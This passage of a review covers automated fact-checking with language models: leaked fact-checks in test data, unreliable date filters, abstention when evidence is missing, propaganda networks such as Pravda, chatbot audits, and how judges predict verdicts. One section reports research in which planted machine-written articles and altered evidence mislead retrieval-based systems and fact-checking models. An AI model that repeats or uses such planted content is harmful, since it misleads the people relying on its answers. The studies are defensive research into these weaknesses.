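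To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking organisation, had refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or the like. Of the other 75, fact-checkers had refuted 49 through the claim's source, by showing that it didn't support the claim (35) or wasn't credible, as with a satirical article (14). They had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For five, they found no trustworthy support, and for one they relied on experts.

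Searching by a claim's wording works badly for the 49 claims. One, for example, held that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. Fact-checkers compared it with the tax legislation behind it, which contained no such plan. The legislation doesn't mention the claim, so it becomes counter-evidence only once someone knows that the claim was based on it. Even a claim that sounds easy to look up may have to be traced to its source. Fact-checkers could find no comparable statistics for a claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women, and refuted it because its source was a ten-year-old document from the American aid agency USAID.

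The 75 claims are a small sample from two organisations, and the counts record only the main method that fact-checkers used, so direct counter-evidence may also have existed for some of the 49. Still, the study identifies a gap in the design of these systems that later ones have only partly closed. DEFAME's reverse image search can trace a picture to its earlier uses, and removing this search lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 73.7% on a benchmark of images shared out of context. Neither FIRE nor ClaimCheck has a separate step for tracing a written claim to its origin.

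### Later fact-checks in the search results

The shark claim is easy to refute today because the fact-check is online. Published fact-checks distort tests that use old claims, since a system can copy the verdict instead of working one out. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with Google results. At least 69.7% of its 16,244 false claims came with a fact-check or another text that discussed the verdict. Blocking fact-checkers' websites would not have removed all of it, because other sites repeat their findings. For a false story about the will of the singer Merle Haggard, the leaked evidence was a Pinterest page containing the words "Fake news reports".

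Glockner and colleagues then trained a BERT model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results without showing it the claims. Its macro-F1 was 0.60 on claims with leaked evidence and 0.22 on the rest. Adding the claims raised the 0.22 only to 0.26. The leaks also helped on Snopes claims, though less. They also reviewed 16 datasets and found none that combined real-world false claims with evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks.

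The usual remedy is to block fact-checking sites and limit the search to pages published before the claim. DEFAME does both when it searches the web, and ClaimCheck applies the date limit. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, show that the date limit is unreliable. They took 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known and searched Google for pages published before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

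Some pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed recent headlines beside an old article or displayed the wrong date. A page could also reveal an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war. El Lahib and colleagues collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade them. A fact-checker that reads three pages per query would therefore encounter fewer leaks, but its date limit could fail in the same ways.

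Newer datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC. Of the items with a reliable date, 18.8% were published after the claim. On claims labelled supported or refuted, the model Qwen3-14B was right 78.2% of the time when given only evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% of the time when given all the evidence.

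Hindsight doesn't explain all of this 6.3-point gap (before rounding). For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan could not date any evidence to before the claim, so the model had none to read. For the other claims, the gap was 3.1 points. The 54% fits the argument about missing counter-evidence but doesn't prove it, because many pages had no usable date.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) presents QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims. It excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites and uses a search engine's date filter. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence in this dataset was newer than the claim, and that adding it made almost no difference to accuracy. But most of these dates came from web addresses and search results, so the figure could miss pages updated later.

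### Breaking news and what to return

Allowing only evidence available by the claim's date is stricter than real fact-checking, since a fact-checker who starts two days later can use whatever has appeared by then. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a benchmark of 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025. Models are tested with the evidence available three days before the event, on the day and three days after. The correct answer is "ambiguous" when that evidence doesn't settle the claim, as was the case for 84% of claims before the event, 36% on the day and 34% three days later.

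The sharp fall suggests that evidence arrives quickly for widely covered events, the kind LiveFact draws from Google's world news. A rumour that no outlet has investigated could stay ambiguous for much longer. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) introduces a "real-time" benchmark that is even more selective, accepting only events that several independent sources confirm.

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied harder cases in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*. They collected 1,963 real news items from June 2024 to September 2025 and used a language model to make 1,524 false ones by changing names, places, dates, style and other details. They hid each item's original source from the search, so a system had to find evidence in other outlets' coverage. In a sample of 100 items, 37 had no reliable evidence, compared with 15 to 21 in three older datasets. The fact-checking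 system DEFAME answered "not enough information" for 45.6% of the items.

The detection system EASE never abstains. If the evidence is too weak, it relies on a language model's general knowledge, and if that is also unreliable, it judges the item by its tone. In its developers' comparison, EASE was right on 75.6% of items, against 69.8% for DEFAME. But the scoring counted DEFAME's undecided answers as "fake", so every real story it left undecided for lack of evidence became a false alarm.

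Tone is a weak basis for a verdict. Verdicts based on tone alone were right 53.5% of the time, while labelling every item real would have been right 56% of the time. Adding tone to the other two stages raised EASE's accuracy from 65.9% to 75.6%, but the language model had altered the style of some false items, so part of the gain may come from how the researchers made them. Language models can also write soberly on request, and Wei, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that soberly written news can mislead this stage.

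When a search finds nothing reliable, a system should normally abstain from giving a verdict. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if reliable sources would already have reported the claim if it were true. That assumption is reasonable for the claim about half a million sharks, but not for a claim about an explosion ten minutes ago. A system that abstains should list the queries it tried, the time of the search and the part of the claim that remains unresolved. A person could then trace the claim's source, or the system could search again the next day.

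Models may need training to abstain when they lack evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the supporting evidence during training and penalises a model for keeping its verdict. Abstention leaves people to check the undecided claims, and a language model can invent any number of local events that nobody else has written about. If DEFAME's rate carried over, about 456 of every 1,000 such stories would remain undecided. Labelling them all false would avoid the extra checking, but it would also reject the first true report of an event.

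## When the evidence is machine-written or planted

Searches for some false claims return many pages that support them, because someone published those pages to influence search results or a language model wrote them without any check on accuracy. A fact-checking system that trusts its sources without assessing them would count such pages as evidence for the claim.

### How these pages get into search results

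Content farms are websites that publish cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising money from search traffic. A language model can merge the top results for a popular query into a new article within seconds, copying any mistakes they contain. Ordinary news outlets use the models too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated. Such articles may well be accurate, but they can add to the number of pages on the web without containing any new reporting.

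Other pages are copies. In February 2026 the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a story about a phone call in which the Ukrainian president supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet with the story and concluded that the call probably never took place. Nine Telegram channels and twenty websites still carried the story on 3 February, in eleven languages. A program that counted pages would have counted these copies as wide international coverage.

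The twenty websites belong to the Pravda network, which automatically translates and republishes pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) reports more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites, while DFRLab counted over 150 sites and more than 80 languages in 2026. The network mostly copies Telegram channels and Russian state media, and DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* found 136,000 mentions of the news agency TASS alone.

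Reputable websites help spread the material. ISD found 919 sites that had linked to the network within a year, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Of these, 81% treated the Pravda article as credible and only 3% identified it as part of a Russia-aligned operation. Search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that refutes a Pravda article can raise its ranking.

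### The dispute over Pravda and chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, argues that the Pravda network publishes for chatbots more than for human readers. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the stories in 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

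Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

The prompts explain much of the disagreement. Alyukov and colleagues used five from NewsGuard's report and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts and the obscure ones. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network when asked about a data void, a subject that reliable sources barely cover, and see little sign that Russia "groomed" the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full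 prompts and coding rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

Their own 5% rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the 21 failures are fewer than the answers to a single prompt, and a different set of 13 prompts could easily have doubled the rate. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a network can invent a subject and fill the resulting data void itself. For example, *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots in NewsGuard's tests repeated a story about the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who doesn't exist. As with the claim about half a million sharks, no reliable outlet had any reason to cover the subject beforehand. A low average failure rate across many subjects is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle a newly invented one.

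### Experiments with polluted collections

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know exactly what they added. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write one false article for each of about 3,000 questions. They added the articles to a collection of Wikipedia or news passages and tested systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. The false text made up 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia one. Accuracy fell by between 14% and 54% of its original level with dense retrieval, and by between 20% and 87% with BM25.

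These tiny shares make the result look more alarming than it is, because every test question had a false article written for it, whereas most questions on the real web would have none. When a question does have one, the experiment shows that the volume of genuine text elsewhere in the collection offers little protection. Accidental errors did less damage. When GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions correctly and sometimes failed, the best system lost 5% of its accuracy on Wikipedia and 15% on news.

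Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested much heavier pollution with newer models. They started with ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and added articles written by GPT-5-nano, up to 20 per question, until machine-written text made up 67% of the pool. The articles combined information from the Google results in one version of the test and contained plausible but wrong details in the other.

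| Study | Added text | Share of collection | Retrieval or ranking | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Pan and colleagues | Articles arguing for a false answer, Wikipedia | Under 0.01% | Dense retrieval | 49.7% | 42.3% |
| Pan and colleagues | Articles arguing for a false answer, news | 0.1% | Dense retrieval | 23.6% | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Articles merged from real results | 67% | BM25 | 68.2% | 67.7% |
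| Yu and colleagues | Articles merged from real results | 67% | Language model | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Misleading articles | 67% | BM25 | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Misleading articles | 67% | Language model | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The merged articles took about 80% of the top ten places, more than their share of the pool, yet accuracy barely changed. One reason is that 67% of them were factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues still warn that a system could come to depend almost entirely on machine-written text without this showing in its accuracy score.

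The misleading articles made up two-thirds of the pool but took only 19% of the top ten places with BM25, and almost none when a language model did the ranking. The model that wrote the answers then cited hardly any of them. This is encouraging, but GPT-5-nano wrote, ranked and read the articles, and it wrote the misleading ones without seeing the pages they had to outrank. A more determined author might do better. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found that false machine-written text quickly rose to the top of the rankings. BM25 was the least affected method in that test, the reverse of the 2023 result, so neither kind of search is reliably safer.

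A misleading page does the most harm once the model relies on it. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models the text of fact-checking articles with the verdicts removed, then altered details in the most relevant sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 17%. The drop partly reflects the scoring, because nearly all the English claims were false and only "refuted" counted as correct, so a model that faithfully followed the altered evidence would be marked wrong. Deleting relevant sentences did less damage than altering them. Earlier research that Shah reviews also found that deliberately poisoning evidence can substantially lower a fact-checking system's accuracy.

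### Whether search favours machine-written text

Several studies have reported that dense retrieval ranks machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets that contain both versions of each passage. Their measure compares the two kinds of text in the top five results, giving the result at rank i a weight of

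w_i = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

The score is the human-written passages' share of the total weight minus the machine-written passages' share. It ranges from −1, when all five passages are machine-written, to 1, when all are human-written. If the first two passages are machine-written and the next three are human-written, the score is about −0.11.

The preference depended on training. The five models trained on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant favoured machine-written text on every dataset. The other eight showed no consistent pattern, and one of them, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the eight the same kind of training, all three shifted towards machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, likewise found no uniform preference before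 such training and a consistent shift after it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a model learns to reward fluency, which machine-written text also has. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because its correlation with the models' scores was very weak (at most 0.033 in absolute value). The preference for machine-written text can also be small, as on FEVER, the collection of altered Wikipedia claims, where four of the five models scored between −0.01 and −0.04. Because the paired passages had the same meaning, these tests don't show that search ranks false text above true text. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports no comparable bias in the models that read the retrieved passages and write an answer.

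### Audits of chatbots that search the web

A chatbot with web search does much of a fact-checker's work when a user asks whether a story is true. NewsGuard regularly tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating at the time. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

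The headline rate depends heavily on this mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot repeats a falsehood for 5% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 80% of malicious ones. Its headline rate would be 35%, but someone who asked only neutral questions would see 5%. The choice of claims matters as much, because each audit uses only ten and a few unusually obscure ones can move the rate by several points.

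NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The share that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because chatbots declined to answer many prompts in the first audit but answered all of them in the second. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots.

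*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran without malicious prompts. They took 15 false stories from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources and asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, with muddled answers counted as failures. NPR also tested ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines failed more often than the chatbots but less often than the AI summaries above search results. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is a fair objection to treating the results as a measure of everyday reliability.

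Suzgun and colleagues used ordinary news instead. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages.

| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | Ten false claims; neutral, leading and malicious prompts | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | Ten false claims | Over 28% repeated the claim |
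| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 false stories; neutral and leading questions | About 25% failed to debunk |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 6 | 2,100 questions about real news | 69% to 96% correct |
| Suzgun and colleagues, altered questions | Not all six | Real news with a false detail in the question | 19% to 70% correct |

The last two rows show how much the wording of a question matters. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly did far worse when the question contained a subtle false detail, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These errors occurred without any planted evidence, so some of the failures in the propaganda audits may also come from chatbots going along with a leading question. Cleaner search results wouldn't fix those.

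### Defences

One defence is to judge the source before reading the passage. In what Wei and colleagues call evidence reliability modelling, the system estimates whether a page is trustworthy as well as relevant. The simplest version is a blocklist. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested one on 2,183 search results in nine languages, 388 of which supported a Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist caught only 35% of the 388, and 57% of the pages it flagged didn't support the narrative. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. GPT-5.4, which read the text of each page, caught 69% of the 388, and 27% of the pages it flagged didn't support the narrative.

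This was a hard test for a blocklist, because a page can support a narrative through opinion or selective emphasis without stating anything false. A list of known Pravda sites would presumably do better against copies of Pravda articles, but it would need constant updating as new domains appear. Blocking those sites also doesn't stop other sites from spreading the same stories. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same claims from other propaganda sites. Models also sometimes cite sources they can identify as unreliable. In a small test published by the AI critic Gary Marcus, OpenAI's o3 could explain that Pravda was unreliable, yet cited it in response to two of seven prompts.

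Counting independent origins instead of pages would deal with copies more directly. A system could group near-identical passages and their translations, trace links and credits back to the earliest version, and count each group once. Suppose that a report is twice as likely to appear if an event happened as if it didn't. With n independent reports,

odds after the reports = odds before × 2ⁿ

If one report doubles the odds, twenty independent reports would multiply them by about a million, but twenty copies of the same report should still only double them. This method would count the twenty Pravda pages about the phone call as one report from a radio station that rarely covers politics.

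None of the experiments above tests how much this would improve verdicts. It should work best against open copying like the Pravda network's. A language model could instead rewrite one story as twenty apparently separate reports with different details and no credits. In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) call the result of such coordination "synthetic consensus". Grouping by similarity could also merge honest reports from journalists who witnessed the same event.

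The strictest defence is to search only vetted sources. This would exclude most planted pages, though not all, since ISD found that The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes had each linked to Pravda articles as if they were legitimate. It would also exclude much useful evidence. Without any search, the accuracy of the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. A vetted list would reduce accuracy less than that, and the loss would mainly affect local news and languages with few listed outlets. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found it by searching the open web, but would have missed it if limited to well-known English-language outlets.

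## Predicting the verdict

Once a system has its evidence, it has to choose a label. Given a claim c, evidence E and a set of possible labels, it picks the label y that it estimates to be most probable:

ŷ = argmax_y P(y | c, E)

The labels are usually "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and some datasets add "conflicting evidence".

### From inference to verdicts

Usmanova and colleagues trace this formulation to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two large collections of sentence pairs, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), made it a standard task for language software. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The stage is empty" and leaves open whether the man is famous. In fact-checking, the first text is the evidence and the second is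 the claim, and the three labels become "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". The fit is imperfect because a fact-checker may have eight passages instead of one sentence, and none of the three original labels covers passages that disagree with each other.

A fine-tuned classifier, such as a version of BERT, reads the claim and the evidence together and computes a score z for each label. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

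P(y | c, E) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Scores of 2.0 for "supported", 0.5 for "refuted" and 1.0 for "not enough evidence" give probabilities of 63%, 14% and 23%. Training adjusts the model over thousands of examples to raise the probability of the label that annotators chose. The resulting classifier is fast, but it learns the labels and quirks of a single dataset.

A generative language model can do the same job from written instructions, and researchers call a model used this way a judge. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) prompts three small models to use only the five sentences supplied, to watch for units, numbers and qualifiers such as "approximately", and to return one of three labels. As with check-worthiness, changing the task takes only a new instruction, but the verdicts can depend heavily on its wording.

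### Two passages that disagree

Take the invented claim "Mayor Anna Holt has closed half of Norbridge's public libraries since 2022" and two passages:

- A: "The council has shut six of Norbridge's twelve public libraries since 2022."
- B: "Only three of Norbridge's twelve public libraries have closed since 2022."

Suppose that a classifier reads each passage separately and produces these probabilities:

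| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passage A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Passage B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.175 |

If the system picks the label with the highest average, it returns "supported" by a narrow margin, and someone who sees only the label won't know that one of the two passages contradicts the claim. A system with a fourth label could instead return "conflicting evidence" whenever one passage clearly supports the claim and another clearly refutes it.

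That answer may be premature too. If passage B dates from 2023 and passage A from 2025, both can be right, and the later count supports the claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) therefore tell their judges to answer "conflicting" only if nothing in the passages, such as a correction or a later date, resolves the disagreement. Their prompt also requires evidence for the whole claim before a judge may answer "supported". Passage A says that the council shut the libraries but doesn't mention the mayor, so a strict judge could answer "not enough evidence" even without passage B.

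### A larger model, more votes or several roles

Pavlíček and colleagues studied whether extra computing power for predicting a verdict is best used to run a larger model, to ask the same model several times, or to divide the work among several roles. To keep retrieval out of the comparison, they prepared a fixed packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. A packet usually held eight passages, some written by the dataset's annotators for that claim and the rest for other claims on similar subjects. Of the 300 claims, 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence, so a program that always gave the same answer could score at most 35%.

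Two of the judges were versions of the open model Qwen 3.5, one with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 27 billion. For the vote, the 9B model judged each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority decided the verdict.

In the multi-role procedure, called the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger, both language models, propose quotations that support or refute the claim. Ordinary code checks that the quotations occur in the passages. An auditor, also a language model, then reads each quotation without being told what it is supposed to prove, and labels it as showing the claim to be true, false or neither. The code accepts a finding only if the auditor's label matches the proposer's and the finding passes some fixed rules. If no finding survives, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers scored as "not enough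 evidence".

| System | Correct (of 300) | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | "Not enough evidence" correct (of 45) | "Conflicting" correct (of 45) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 50 | 33 | 7 |
| Judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 28 | 38 | 1 |
| Judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 38 | 36 | 1 |
| Judge, Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 79 | 22 | 42 | 0 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 49 | 33 | 6 |
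| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 153 | 32 | 35 | 0 |

The larger Qwen judge (27B) scored lower than the smaller one (9B) mainly because it answered "not enough evidence" more often, for 151 claims against 93. Annotators had judged 59 of those 151 claims to be supported by the evidence. One of them said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted this as sufficient, while the 27B and Gemma judges did not. Since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, the larger models arguably followed it more faithfully and lost points for doing so.

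Whether such caution is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The 9B judge got 153 verdicts right and 50 wrong, while the 27B judge got 118 right and 28 wrong. If an abstention is worth nothing and a wrong verdict does k times as much harm as a correct one does good, the 27B judge is the better choice when k is above 35/22, or about 1.6. An organisation that publishes verdicts under its own name would probably put k higher than that, but one that has people review every verdict might not.

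The vote of five got ten more claims right than a single judgement, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7). This gain is small given that 8% of verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the two methods, which differed only in the order of the passages and the number of readings.

On its own, the Tribunal scored between 153 and 164 with the six combinations of models, always below the 9B judge. It abstained on almost half of the claims and almost never found the evidence conflicting. It was more useful as a second opinion. When its decisions overrode the judge's and its abstentions left the judge's verdict in place, 195 verdicts were correct, about as many as with the vote and at a similar cost. This also overturned seven verdicts that the judge had got right.

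The Tribunal's results depended heavily on the choice of auditor and little on which models proposed quotations, so the procedure behaved much like a second judge as cautious as the auditor. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. A panel of models from different companies may be less of a safeguard than it appears.

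The fixed rules caused some abstentions. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained three estimates between 8.2% and 10.9%. Both Qwen judges and the Gemma judge refuted the claim, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the 27B version, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the claim was false, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a year.

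### When the evidence is missing

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran two of the judges and two versions of the Tribunal on packets that contained only passages written for other claims, so the right response was normally to abstain. The 9B judge gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal gave a verdict on 38 with a 9B auditor and on 25 with a 27B auditor.

Between 63% and 81% of these decisions matched the annotators' verdicts, so many were probably not random guesses. Some passages may have been relevant by chance, and a model may have remembered the answer from its training data. Other decisions were mistakes. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the 9B Tribunal quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 and returned "refuted". The code accepted the quotation because it was genuine, but the passage was about an unrelated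 news story.

The larger model abstained more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. A system's abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that it recognises missing evidence. A fairer test would compare its abstention rates on the same claims with and without the evidence.

### How length and order change the verdict

In a real system, the useful passage may sit among thousands of words of other text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects models' verdicts. It tested five open models on claims from three datasets and used only the labels "supported" and "refuted". The correct evidence was placed at eleven positions within filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with a total length of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

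Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, although not steadily. It was usually highest with the evidence near the beginning or end and lower with the evidence in the middle. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when it saw only the claim and the evidence. With the evidence halfway through 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 52%, below the 62% it achieved with no evidence. Qwen3-32B was much steadier on the same dataset, with accuracy between 70% and 84% at every length and position, compared with 64% without evidence.

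Filler about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, while real search results tend to discuss the right subject without settling the claim, so the experiment may understate how difficult they are to handle. It still suggests some simple precautions, such as giving the model fewer passages, putting the most relevant ones first or last, and repeating the judgement with the passages in a different order to see whether the verdict changes.

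### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

A model can also reach a correct verdict from memory. Without any evidence, the five models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested judged between 53% and 83% of claims correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Memory is less useful for finer distinctions. In a test with more detailed truth ratings, described in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models relying on built-in knowledge had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

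*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* introduces a direct test of this dependence. A model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four rounds. If the model relies on the evidence, it should switch to "not enough evidence" once no relevant sentence is left. With a₀ as the accuracy on the full document and a_r as the accuracy after r rounds of deletion, the share of accuracy that remains is

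g_r = a_r / a₀

and a lower value indicates greater dependence on the evidence. The table shows results for claims from FEVER that the full document either supports or refutes.

| Model | Accuracy with full document | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
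| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

A correct verdict after one deletion doesn't prove that a model is using its memory, because the document may contain another sentence that settles the claim. This probably explains much of Gemini's result, since nearly all of its remaining accuracy disappeared after further deletions. It is a poor explanation for the model with ordinary fine-tuning, which kept 89% of its accuracy after four rounds of deletion. That model would rank first in the table on accuracy alone, although it depended least on the evidence.

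The last two rows differ partly because of the training data. The study left out claims originally labelled "not enough evidence", so ordinary fine-tuning never taught the model to give that answer. The alternative method did, by removing the evidence, but it was less accurate on unfamiliar material. On Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for ordinary fine-tuning.

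Retrieved evidence can also make verdicts less accurate. Usmanova and colleagues found that adding search results to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 64% to 71% on AVeriTeC but lowered it from 54% to 35% on ClimateCheck, where the model must compare informal social-media posts with scientific abstracts. Replacing search results with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the two Llama models and four datasets. Poor retrieval therefore causes many of the errors that look like poor judgement in a complete system.

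### Tests of stronger models

The 9B model's advantage over the 27B one may not hold in other setups, because Pavlíček and colleagues ran compressed versions of their models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and developed the judge's prompt on the 9B model. In a test of ClaimCheck on 100 claims, Putta and colleagues found that switching off reasoning throughout the system lowered accuracy from 75% to 54%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 67% in the same system, which they attribute to prompts written for Qwen3. Versions with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters both scored about 76%, so size alone brought no benefit there either.

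In a test by Usmanova and colleagues, a frontier model scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. The model may have memorised some answers, because benchmark claims are often old enough to appear in training data. A good score from memory is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a newly invented falsehood. The lower score with retrieved evidence suggests that poor search results can mislead even a very capable model, or that it can follow an instruction to rely on them when it could have answered correctly without them.

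*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) is the best recent comparison of verdicts based on supplied evidence. It compares a frontier language model, Astra, with Jev, a much cheaper verifier that outputs a decision without generating text. On 495 claims, Astra scored 73.8 and Jev 73.3 on a form of accuracy that weights each label equally, a difference that chance could easily explain. Astra cost 187 times as much. The two disagreed on about 15% of the claims, with Jev right on 41 of them and Astra on 34, so their errors overlapped less than those of the Qwen and Gemma judges. The first author runs a company that sells claim verification, which calls for some caution, although every prediction and prompt has been released. The result also concerns whether a given source supports a statement, which is a narrower question than whether a rumour is true.

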